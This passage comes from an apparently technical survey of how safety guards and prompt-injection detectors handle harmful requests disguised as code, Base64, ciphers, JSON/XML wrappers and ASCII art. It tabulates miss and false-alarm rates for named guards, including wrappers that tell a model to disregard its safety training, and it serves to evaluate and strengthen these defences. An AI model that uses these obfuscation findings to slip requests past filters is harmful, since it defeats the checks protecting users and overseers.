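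The mix of harmless prompts used to set the threshold also affects the result. When the threshold was set only on harmless prompts that contained alarming words, the linear classifier caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusal did, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the assistants refused about 4%. The matched threshold also depended on only about 24 flagged prompts per model, so a real comparison should use a larger harmless set.

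Matching false-alarm rates can also show whether a low catch rate comes from the threshold. At its normal threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasively framed requests whose plain versions it had flagged. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a lower threshold would recover many of the misses. When a guard is tested on code, its miss rate is worth reporting both at the normal threshold, which is what users will get, and at a matched false-alarm rate, which shows what recalibration could achieve.

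Mishra and colleagues undercounted refusals because they identified them by searching for stock phrases. Another model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts in which the search had found none of these phrases, and only 13 of the replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The assistants' true refusal rate was therefore above 32%, which makes the monitors that read at the end of the request look even weaker. A phrase search works for guard blocks because the tester knows the exact message, but it is unreliable for refusals that an assistant writes itself.

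### What wrong labels do to a miss rate

All of these rates assume that the test set's labels are right. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) examined some of the errors that their guard, an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, made on five public prompt benchmarks. They judged a substantial share of the apparent misses to be reasonable decisions. One prompt labeled unsafe asked for the driver's license number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, and another asked how to avoid getting involved in illegal gambling. Some were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one". Annotators had labeled these after seeing the whole conversation, but the guard saw only the fragment. Every miss they examined from OpenAI's moderation benchmark was a personal account of an injury or self-harm, and policies differ on whether those are unsafe.

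They found real misses too, often harmful requests inside long fictional stories. They give no counts, so readers cannot use their analysis to correct the published scores. The analysis also covers only prompts where the guard disagreed with the benchmark's label. If a safe prompt is mislabeled unsafe and the guard flags it, the guard gets credit and nobody rechecks the label. Correcting labels only where the guard disagreed can therefore raise its score but never lower it. In a fairer check, people relabel a random sample of all the prompts without seeing the guard's decisions.

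The effect on the miss rate is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of the supposedly harmful prompts that are actually harmless, m the guard's true miss rate, and a its false-alarm rate on the mislabeled prompts. Then

measured miss rate = (1 − w) × m + w × (1 − a).

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong in this way and the guard flags 5% of harmless prompts in either format. If it truly misses 5% of harmful requests in prose and 40% in code, the measured miss rates are 14% and 45.5%. As in the earlier example, the difference shrinks a little, from 35 to 31.5 percentage points. The ratio of the code miss rate to the prose miss rate changes much more, from 8 to about 3. Differences in percentage points are safer to report than ratios when the labels are uncertain.

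Wrong labels in the harmless set also affect matched comparisons. Zaratiana and colleagues found prompts labeled safe that asked for a hit man or for the size of a fatal dose. A good guard gives such prompts high scores, so they use up some of the permitted false alarms. If 8 of 24 permitted false alarms are really harmful requests, only 16 are left for harmless prompts. This makes the threshold higher than intended, so the guard misses more harmful prompts.

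### Calculating the change between formats

Suppose a guard reads 300 harmful requests in prose and then as code. It misses 30 in prose and 120 as code, including 20 that it misses in both:

| | Missed as code | Caught as code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in prose | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Caught in prose | 100 | 170 | 270 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | 300 |

The guard's miss rate rises from 10% for requests in prose to 40% for the same requests as code. Of the 300 requests, the guard missed 100 only when they were written as code and 10 only when they were written in prose, so the difference is (100 − 10) / 300 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

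To find the uncertainty, give each request a value d. Let d be 1 if the guard misses it only as code, −1 if it misses it only in prose, and 0 if the label stays the same. The average of d is 0.30, the difference just calculated. The square of d is 1 for each of the 110 requests whose label changed and 0 for the rest, so its average is 110/300 = 0.367. The variance of d is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

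0.367 − 0.30² = 0.277.

The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by the number of requests:

√(0.277 / 300) = 0.0304.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or 1.96 × 0.0304 = 0.060. The miss rate therefore rises by 30 points, with an interval of about 24 to 36. This interval assumes a bell curve, which is reasonable with 300 requests and 110 changed labels. With 50 requests and the same proportions, the interval would be about 15 to 45 points.

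The interval would be slightly wider, about 23.5 to 36.5, if the same miss rates had come from two separate sets of 300 requests. Pairing adds little precision here because the guard missed only 20 requests in both formats, compared with about 12 expected if misses in the two formats were independent.

The same formula gives a rough interval for Zhang and colleagues' result. WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 requests in prose and 28 as code, a difference of 70 points. It missed only two in prose, so at most two requests can have gone from missed to blocked when written as code. The margin is therefore 9 to 10 points either way.

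These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of requests, not from wrong labels, unfaithful rewritings or changes in hosted models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of their test conditions on different days, the rate of harmful answers changed by a median of 2 points and by as much as 10.

### What to report

Another tester needs enough detail to repeat the test and see what the guard did. For hosted systems, the test date matters as well as the version. Zhang and colleagues could not repeat some of their tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash because Google had retired the model.

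The prompt template and the verdict rule can also change the result. Mishra and colleagues report that they gave Llama Guard 3 each prompt as the only user message in the model's own template, with the default harm categories, and used the probabilities of its two verdict words as the score. GLiGuard's F1 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark is 73.0 if only its safe-or-unsafe output counts, but 69.0 if a predicted harm category can also mark a prompt as unsafe. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly harmful prompts, the same change raises F1 from 93.4 to 97.7. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the second rule because it had the best average on the same benchmarks they reported, which makes the headline score slightly too favorable.

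For the invented test of 300 requests, a sufficient entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Guard version and date | Exact model name and revision; tested October 5, 2026 |
| Prompt template | Developer's default; request as the only user message; all default categories |
| Threshold and rule | Unsafe at a score of 0.5 or more; no other output changes the label |
| Text the guard read | The Python prompt exactly as sent, with no decoding |
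| Harmful requests | 20 missed in both formats, 10 only in prose, 100 only as code, 170 in neither |
| False alarms, same format | 21 of 300 harmless requests written as Python; 12 of the same 300 in prose |

Testers should also publish the guard's score for every request, so that others can apply a different threshold or correct a label and recalculate the rates. They can do this without releasing harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues published the judgments for each prompt but give the answers only to researchers who ask.

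## How often guards miss harmful prompts written as code or notation

Llama Guard misses most harmful requests wrapped in code. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on 100 harmful prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset. It caught 72 when they were written in prose, 20 when they were wrapped in code and 12 when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It therefore missed 80% of the code-wrapped prompts, close to the 72% of Python prompts that WildGuard missed in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

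Two larger tests cover encodings and data formats. Yang, Fu and colleagues (*DecipherGuard*, 2025) ran 1,879 harmful prompts through existing guards before and after applying ten jailbreak techniques. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (*BELLS-O*, 2026) compared 33 systems, some of them purpose-built guards and the rest general language models asked to judge prompts. They also tested 19 of the 33 on rewritten prompts.

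### Miss rates by format

| Format | Guard | Harmful prompts | Missed in prose | Missed in this format | Harmless prompts flagged in this format | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python program | WildGuard | 100 | 2% | 72% | – | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Code wrapper | Llama Guard 8B | 100 | 28% | 80% | – | Yang and colleagues, *AdaptiveGuard*, September 2025 |
| First-order logic | WildGuard | 100 | 2% | 70% | – | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
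| JSON, XML or Markdown | GPT-5.2 as a judge | 620 | about 8% | 4% | 48% | Waibl and colleagues, June 2026 |
| JSON, XML or Markdown | Lakera Guard | 620 | about 10% | 0% | 100% | Waibl and colleagues, June 2026 |
| JSON, XML or Markdown | Llama Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 620 | – | 47% | 37% | Waibl and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Base64 | Llama Guard 8B | 100 | 28% | 88% | – | Yang and colleagues, *AdaptiveGuard*, September 2025 |
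| Base64 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 1,879 | 18% | 97% | – | Yang and colleagues, *DecipherGuard*, September 2025 |
| Caesar cipher | Llama Guard 3 8B | 1,879 | 18% | 95% | – | Yang and colleagues, *DecipherGuard*, September 2025 |
| Five encodings, mixed | GPT-5.2 as a judge | 620 | about 8% | 6% | 0% | Waibl and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Five encodings, mixed | Lakera Guard | 620 | about 10% | 25% | 58% | Waibl and colleagues, June 2026 |
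| Five encodings, mixed | Llama Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 620 | – | 100% | 0% | Waibl and colleagues, June 2026 |

A dash means the test did not include that measurement. The prose figures for the BELLS-O rows are approximate. Waibl and colleagues rewrote only part of their prose test set, and they left out hate speech because those prompts are mostly statements rather than requests. The prose figures average the guard's results over the ten remaining harm categories, so a difference of two or three points between prose and another format means little.

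### Code wrappers

The AdaptiveGuard test used a wrapper called Code Chameleon, which embeds the request in a code snippet or comment. In the example Yang and colleagues give, the request remains readable English inside a Python class. Llama Guard let 80 of the 100 prompts through. If they all looked like this example, they contained the same harmful words as they would have in prose.

Differences in harm categories cannot explain this. Llama Guard caught 72 requests in prose and 20 in the wrapper, so it must have missed at least 52 of the 72 (72%) once they were wrapped. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the miss rate on code runs from 71% to 87%. The rise of 52 points has a margin of 10 to 16 points either way, depending on how many prompts the guard missed in prose but caught in code.

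The third disguise in the test also resembles code. It splits the request into pieces, stores them as variables and includes an instruction for the assistant to join them. Yang and colleagues class it as a template attack. Llama Guard caught 50 of these prompts, far more than with the wrapper that left the words intact, perhaps because the instructions around the pieces looked suspicious. A single miss rate for "code" therefore depends heavily on which wrapper the tester picks.

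The DecipherGuard test included two code attacks, Code Chameleon and one that hides the request in an innocent-looking programming task. Yang and colleagues plot the results for both, but their text gives only the average over all ten attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught 81.6% of the prompts in prose and an average of 57.5% after they were disguised. Base64, the Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places) and translation into Zulu account for about 20 points of that 24-point drop. On the other seven attacks, the guard caught about 76% on average, not much less than in prose.

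That figure averages the two code attacks with five templates such as role-play instructions, so it doesn't show how often Llama Guard missed the code prompts. If Llama Guard caught every template prompt, it could have reached that average by catching only about 17% of the code prompts. The result is consistent with the 80% miss rate from the smaller test, but also with a much lower one. The evidence for the table's high miss rates on source code is therefore limited to two guards, each tested on 100 requests, and neither test included harmless code.

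### Character encodings

Encodings gave the clearest results. Llama Guard 3 caught 2.6% of 1,879 harmful prompts in Base64 and 4.8% of the same number in the Caesar cipher, compared with 32.7% of prompts in Zulu.

OpenAI's moderation service did even worse than Llama Guard, catching 76.6% of the prompts in prose and 39.2% across the ten attacks. Yang and colleagues do not list its rate for each encoding, but report that their modified guard beat it by 74 to 98 percentage points on the three obfuscation attacks. The modified guard caught 98.7% of the Base64 prompts and 76.3% of the Zulu ones, so OpenAI's service must have caught about 1% in Base64 and at most about 3% in Zulu.

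The figures from BELLS-O look far better. GPT-5.2 caught 93.9% of encoded prompts and Lakera Guard 75.0%, although Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught none. These rates pool five encodings, which Waibl and colleagues assigned to the prompts in rotation: Base64, ROT13 (a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13), Morse code, Braille and leetspeak, which swaps some letters for digits. Leetspeak is legible to a reader who knows no cipher. If each encoding covered a fifth of the prompts, a guard that could read only leetspeak would catch up to 20% of the total. This matters little for GPT-5.2 because its pooled rate is so high, but a guard that caught 30% might read leetspeak and little else.

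The next table shows the share of harmful prompts that guards caught and the share of harmless prompts they flagged, both for prose and for encoded prompts. The encoded results use 620 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| System | Harmful caught, prose | Harmful caught, encoded | Harmless flagged, prose | Harmless flagged, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 92% | 93.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
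| GPT-5 nano | about 92% | 93.6% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 29.0% | – | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 95% | 91.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 65% | 67.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 75% | 97.9% | 0% | 81% |
| Mistral Large 3 | about 91% | 52.7% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Ministral 14B | – | 30.2% | – | 24% |
| Ministral 3B | about 93% | 77.7% | 1.7% | 66% |
| Lakera Guard | about 90% | 75.0% | 20.3% | 58% |

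GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-120b performed almost as well on encoded requests as on plain ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most encoded harmful prompts of any system in this table, but it also flagged 81 of the 100 harmless ones, so it mostly reacted to the encoding. Some of those flags may come from a separate filter that Anthropic runs around its models, because Waibl and colleagues count a block by the provider as a verdict of "harmful". Ministral 3B also flagged many harmless prompts (66%) while catching 78% of the harmful ones, which makes it less useful than Mistral Large 3 despite its higher catch rate.

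Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the encoded prompts, harmful or harmless. It is designed to detect attacks, and an encoded question may not contain one, so it did not necessarily fail at its task.

### Data formats

Waibl and colleagues report results for structural obfuscation, which buries the request in JSON, XML or Markdown. This is the closest format they report to source code or formal logic, for which they give no separate results. The median general model caught 96% of the harmful requests in this format, and all 14 general models caught at least 81%.

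These catch rates are higher than many of the same models reached in prose, probably because of the wrappers. Some wrappers imitate a policy update and tell the assistant to disregard its safety training, so a model can flag the prompt based on the wrapper alone. The median general model flagged 44% of harmless requests in the same wrappers, compared with 2% of harmless encoded prompts, which supports this explanation. Lakera Guard flagged every prompt in this group, so its miss rate of zero doesn't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

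Lakera Guard mainly looks for attacks, so its makers might defend those flags, but Waibl and colleagues label each prompt by what it requests. Some of the wrappers contain attack instructions, so these figures are a poor guide to how a guard would handle a plain JSON object that holds only the request. Without those instructions, the guard would have less to detect, and both its catch rate and its false alarms could be lower.

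GPT-5 mini did separate the two groups well, catching 92.9% of the harmful prompts in these wrappers and flagging 1% of the harmless ones. A language model can therefore judge the request itself despite the attack instructions around it.

### Why guards miss these prompts

The best explanation for the results in Base64 and the Caesar cipher is that guards cannot judge a request they cannot decode. The strongest evidence comes from another format in BELLS-O, ASCII art, which draws each letter as a pattern of keyboard characters. GPT-5.2 caught 93.9% of the encoded requests but only 11.6% of the same requests in ASCII art, and it flagged none of the harmless ones in either. Its policy and instructions were the same in both cases, so it could probably read the encoded requests but not the ASCII art. The median detection rate for ASCII art across all 14 general models was 10%. PIGuard and LLM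 Guard, two dedicated attack detectors, caught at least 90% of the harmful ASCII art prompts, but they also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ones.

A tester could check this explanation by asking a guard's underlying model to write out the decoded request. If the model decodes a prompt correctly but the guard still misses it, the miss would need another explanation.

Llama Guard 3 probably misses prompts like the Code Chameleon example because its safety training contained few harmful requests in that form. Decoding cannot be the main problem, since the words in the example are in plain view and the guard is a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is capable enough to read a short Python class. Yang and colleagues note that Llama Guard's training data did not include jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the same model on 940 disguised prompts raised its average catch rate from 58% to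 92% without making it larger, so it evidently had unused ability. But every one of those training prompts was harmful, so some of the gain may come from the guard learning to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

Part of the loss may also come from the threshold. Yang and colleagues report a combined score which implies that Llama Guard 3 flagged only about 0.1% of 2,000 ordinary prompts, so a developer would have room to lower its threshold. The published labels do not show how many of the missed prompts a lower threshold would catch.

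Guards may also miss these prompts because a code wrapper adds a lot of harmless text, which dilutes the harmful part if the guard judges the prompt as a whole. Two formats in BELLS-O isolate this effect reasonably well by placing a harmful question in plain English among harmless questions and answers on subjects such as cooking or gardening. The harmful question comes last in one format and earlier in the other.

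| System | Harmful caught, prose | Harmful question last | Harmful question earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 92% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 95% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| Lakera Guard | about 90% | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 92.3% | 76.0% |
| Ministral 3B | about 93% | 73.9% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | about 91% | 88.2% | 32.4% |

The added text did not lower recall for the first three systems, although Lakera Guard flagged 41% to 49% of the harmless prompts in these formats, about twice its rate in prose. Mistral Large 3 lost very little recall when the harmful question came last, but lost most of it when the question came earlier. The two formats contain similar amounts of harmless text, so position seems to matter more than quantity for this model. It may be classifying the question that an assistant would answer next. The same weakness could affect code,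 since a request in a comment near the top of a long program would also come early, but neither test of code wrappers varied the request's position.

PIGuard and the two versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught less than 7% of the harmful questions in both formats. These models are built to detect attacks rather than harmful content, so their low catch rates shouldn't be attributed to dilution. An older Prompt Guard caught only about 5% of harmful prompts written in plain prose with no surrounding text.

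Dilution thus affects some models but not others. It could contribute to Llama Guard's misses on wrapped code, and the empty-wrapper control described earlier would measure how much. But it can't explain the misses on Base64, because there the whole prompt is the encoded request.

### Does detection need general capability?

The result for the older Prompt Guard comes from BELLS, the benchmark that preceded BELLS-O. The BELLS paper, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), makes the strong claim that general capabilities are necessary to detect a diverse range of misuse and jailbreaks, and that no amount of specialised training can replace a capable model. Its title refers to a familiar argument in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones.

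Mariaccia and colleagues tested five specialised systems and six general models in January and February 2025. The general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The test had 990 prompts in prose, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The disguised harmful prompts were 3,557 story or role-play prompts, 548 with altered characters (Base64, ROT13, reversed text and similar) and 60 that another model had refined automatically. Mariaccia and colleagues do not mention prompts wrapped in code.

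They ranked the systems by a combined score:

score = ¼ × (disguised harmful prompts caught) + ¼ × (plain harmful prompts caught) + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate).

GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, and it was a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. However, the ranking is weak evidence of how well guards handle particular formats. Prompts with changed characters have a weight of 0.192 within the disguised part, so a guard that missed all of them would lose only about 0.05 from its total. The false-alarm rate covers only ordinary prose, so a guard could flag every encoded prompt without lowering its score.

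The choice of specialised systems also favours the conclusion. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard are built to detect attacks, but the test asked them to recognise harmful topics. LLM Guard caught 0.2% of plain harmful prompts and 79.9% of disguised ones. The main results table in Mariaccia and colleagues swaps the headings for these two columns. Lakera's results by harm category in prose average 66.5%, which is the figure the table lists for disguised prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter has to handle every kind of misuse, which is a fair reason not to rely on an attack detector alone. But the comparison cannot show that a specialised harm detector would fail. The only one they included was Llama Guard 4, which they tested in prose, where it caught about 63% of harmful prompts, less than any of the general models. GPT-4 may have had a small advantage because it supplied the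 first version of the labels.

BELLS-O weakens the earlier claim for requests written in prose. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter version caught 92.7% of the harmful requests, and GPT-5.2 caught 89.5%. Mariaccia is an author of both papers, and Waibl and colleagues write that their results "refine rather than confirm" the earlier reading.

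The general models did better than the dedicated detectors on disguised prompts, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. But among the general models, capability was a poor predictor of how well they did. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, caught 94% of encoded prompts, while the larger GPT-5 mini caught 29%. Claude Haiku 4.5 distinguished encoded harmful requests from harmless ones much better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Waibl and colleagues also compared six pairs of models across all the jailbreak sets, each pairing an older model with a newer one or a smaller model with a larger one. The newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks.

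The test setup may account for some of these reversals. Waibl and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting, which left models little or no room to decode the text step by step before answering. They also gave every model the same short instruction, although a longer one raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on prose prompts by 10 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 4 to 8. The newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, and later models may read encodings and ASCII art better.

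A guard that receives encoded text as it is needs some ability to decode it. Mariaccia and colleagues claim much more than this, and a program that decodes the prompt beforehand could remove even that requirement. For code, where the words are often readable, a guard's training probably matters more than its size. Neither benchmark tests this, because neither includes results for a harm detector such as Qwen3Guard or WildGuard on the disguised prompts. Waibl and colleagues tested most specialised systems only on the task they were built for, so they ran the harm detectors on prose and the attack detectors on jailbreaks.

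### Harm detectors that BELLS-O tested only in prose

This group includes Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, the OpenAI and Azure filters, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that applies a written policy. Their BELLS-O results are useful baselines for a future paired test. The rates below come from 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts written in prose. Of the harmful prompts, 100 are about hacking and malware, the topic most likely to arise in code.

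| Guard | Harmful prompts missed | Hacking and malware prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 5.1% | 1% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 7.5% | 4% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 11.0% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 25.9% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 29.6% | 14% | 2.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 47.1% | 93% | 1.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.7% | 100% | 0% |

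Waibl and colleagues ran Azure's guard once and every other guard five times. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard's miss rate rises from 5.1% to 17.7%.

Azure's service missed 93% of the hacking requests written in prose but only 10% of the hate speech. Rewriting the hacking requests as Python could raise its miss rate by at most 7 percentage points, so testing whether code makes this service miss more prompts requires topics it catches in prose, such as hate speech or self-harm. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 99% of the hacking requests in prose, so rewriting them as code would show clearly how much recall each guard loses.

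## False alarms on ordinary code and structured data

LLM Guard flagged all 620 harmful prompts that Waibl and colleagues drew as ASCII art, the best result of any system on that format, but it also flagged all 100 harmless prompts drawn the same way. A program that flagged all ASCII art regardless of content would get the same score, so the 100% detection rate doesn't show whether LLM Guard can recognise harm.

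Only the harmless prompts reveal this. A simple measure of what the guard has detected is therefore

share of harmful prompts flagged − share of harmless prompts flagged,

with both shares measured in the same format. Statisticians call it Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect guard and 0 for a guard that reacts only to the format.

A guard can learn to react to the format itself if, for example, nearly all the Base64 in its training data comes from attacks. To prevent this, some developers balance formats across harmful and harmless examples.

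### False alarms by transformation

The next table gives median results from BELLS-O for 14 general language models and five attack detectors. Most columns are based on 620 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per transformation, so a single system's false-alarm rate has a margin of error of up to ±10 points.

| Transformation | General models: harmful caught | General models: harmless flagged | Attack detectors: harmful caught | Attack detectors: harmless flagged |
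|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character encodings | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43% |
| JSON, XML or Markdown wrappers | 96.2% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 82% |
| ASCII art | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44% |
| Altered keywords | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51% |
| Rare languages | 80.2% | 0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Added suffix | 90.8% | 0% | 10.3% | 4% |
| Role-play and other persuasion | 85.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 70% |
| Question last among harmless ones | 91.7% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 1% |
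| Question earlier among harmless ones | 89.4% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 5% |

For the attack detectors, the two medians are close together in most rows, and some individual results are worse than chance. Among prompts with altered keywords, LLM Guard flagged 59% of the harmless ones and 38% of the harmful ones, while PIGuard flagged 51% and 39%.

General models can react to format too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99.5% of encoded harmful prompts but also flagged 92% of encoded harmless ones. On the JSON, XML and Markdown wrappers, Ministral 3B had the highest detection rate of the 14 general models (99.7%), but it ranked last by Youden's index because it flagged 78% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5 mini ranked eleventh on detection (92.9%) and first by Youden's index, because it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts.

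In a second BELLS-O dataset, all 836 harmless prompts disguise the same sentence, which isolates the effect of form more strictly. The median general model flagged 2.8% of prompts with one disguise, 5.6% with two, and 23.2% with three or more. The attack detectors' rate rose from 52% to 77%. Because the sentence never changed, the increases must come from the disguises, but the exact rates could be quite different for another sentence.

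### Prompt-injection detectors on structured data

The best evidence on ordinary structured data comes from prompt-injection detectors, which look for instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads. Detecting injections is a different task from detecting harm, so the error rates below are a poor guide to how often Llama Guard or WildGuard would make mistakes on the same text, but they show how strongly format can affect a classifier.

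In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments for agents. Both come with a list of the correct tool calls for each task. Liu replayed these calls without any language model or attacker, so every output was harmless by construction. This produced 339 YAML outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 JSON outputs from τ-bench. To measure detection, Liu then planted attacks in both environments and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless outputs.

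| Detector | Emails, web pages and READMEs flagged | Harmless YAML flagged | Harmless JSON flagged | Injections caught in YAML, at 1% false alarms | Injections caught in JSON, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
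| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The first three columns use each detector's normal threshold. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages, 1.2% of emails, 9.8% of README files (the introductory pages of software projects) and 67% of JSON outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a one-field record confirming a password update. In BELLS-O, the same detector flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in two public injection datasets, so a developer who relied on that figure would have expected far fewer false alarms. One false alarm can stop an agent's whole task, and PIGuard's would have stopped 60% of the AgentDojo tasks.

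Liu also changed the format without changing the content. Stripping HTML tables, badges and links from harmless README files cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. On another AgentDojo set, with 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs, removing the YAML keys (the field names) cut the rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while PIGuard still caught about 74% of the injections. Most of its false alarms in both tests therefore depended on markup.

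PIGuard was still a poor detector without the keys, catching only 3.0% of the injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. At its normal threshold it flagged about 39 harmless outputs, but a 1% rate allows only about 6. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the other 33 also excludes all but about 13 of the 432 injections, so about six harmless outputs scored higher than 97% of the real attacks.

Deleting field names would also be risky for a harm detector. In the JSON version of the loaf request, the key "exclude" is the only sign that the baker does not want milk.

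PIGuard did much better on BIPIA, an older injection benchmark, where it caught 95.1% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These included none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but they had the same kinds of emails, tables and code around the attacks. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine, so having the attack text in the training data did not help PIGuard detect it inside an unfamiliar JSON record.

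Liu concludes from this that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. Horizon-Labs fits this explanation, because its developers trained it on structured tool outputs and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the sources searched. Prompt Guard 2 fits less well, because its documentation mentions no such training, yet it caught more than half the injections in both environments with almost no false alarms. Liu could search the training data of only two of the fifteen detectors, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

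The detectors' rankings were more consistent across the two environments for false alarms than for detection. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 for false alarms but only 0.28 for detection, which could be chance. A false-alarm test on structured data can therefore give a developer results that carry over to other environments, though real tool outputs are messier than simulated ones. *Parallax* (2026) reports a similar problem with agent actions, where an injection classifier wrongly flagged 14 of 50 legitimate development steps.

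### Code reviews and coding exercises

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* tested the filters of three large cloud platforms, which it does not name, before March 10, 2025. Unit 42 is part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in built-in filters. Unit 42 set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts.

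| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Code reviews among them | Maths questions among them | Jailbreak prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 25 | 95 | 114 |

All seven false alarms on the first two platforms were on requests for code review. One blocked prompt contained an ordinary Python script for plotting data. Unit 42 suggests that certain keywords or formats in code set off the filters, but it did not test this, for instance by sending the same questions without the code.

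The study does not give the number of code reviews among the 1,000 prompts, so readers cannot calculate an exact false-alarm rate for code. If the four source datasets contributed equal numbers of prompts, Platform 3 blocked 10% of the code reviews and 38% of the maths questions, and Platform 2 blocked 2.4% of the code reviews. Platform 2 also stopped almost as many jailbreaks as Platform 3, so catching them did not require Platform 3's level of strictness.

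Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, report no false alarms on code. Their classifier reads an assistant's internal activations layer by layer. With each of the four assistants they tested, it flagged no prompts in a harmless set called Codex, but flagged 3% to 6% of the general instructions in another set, Alpaca.

They do not describe the Codex prompts. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) uses a set of the same name and reports that one older method passed 99.39% of it, which matches 163 out of 164. HumanEval, a set of coding exercises that OpenAI published with its original Codex model, has 164 problems, so the Codex set is probably HumanEval. Each HumanEval problem gives the first line of a short Python function and a description of what the function should do.

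These exercises seem to be easy for almost any guard. The older method that flagged at most one Codex prompt also flagged 29% of a set of harmless reasoning questions when run on the same assistant. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested a range of guards on HumanEval and three other harmless sets, and most had low false-alarm rates. A perfect score on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guard can handle code. The sample is also small enough that zero false alarms in 164 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

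Real developers paste much messier material, such as error logs, configuration files and half-finished programs, some of which handle passwords, kill processes or scan networks. *SkillGate* (2026) comes closer to this by testing its detector on 1,500 harmless skill files, which are instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular job. The detector, which looks for malicious files rather than harmful requests, flagged 17 of the 1,500 (1.1%). About 13 of these false alarms came from Base64 text in code examples and API documentation, where it is normal. Two rule-based scanners flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the same files.

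### The cost for a coding assistant

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a coding assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its guard catches 80 of the harmful ones.

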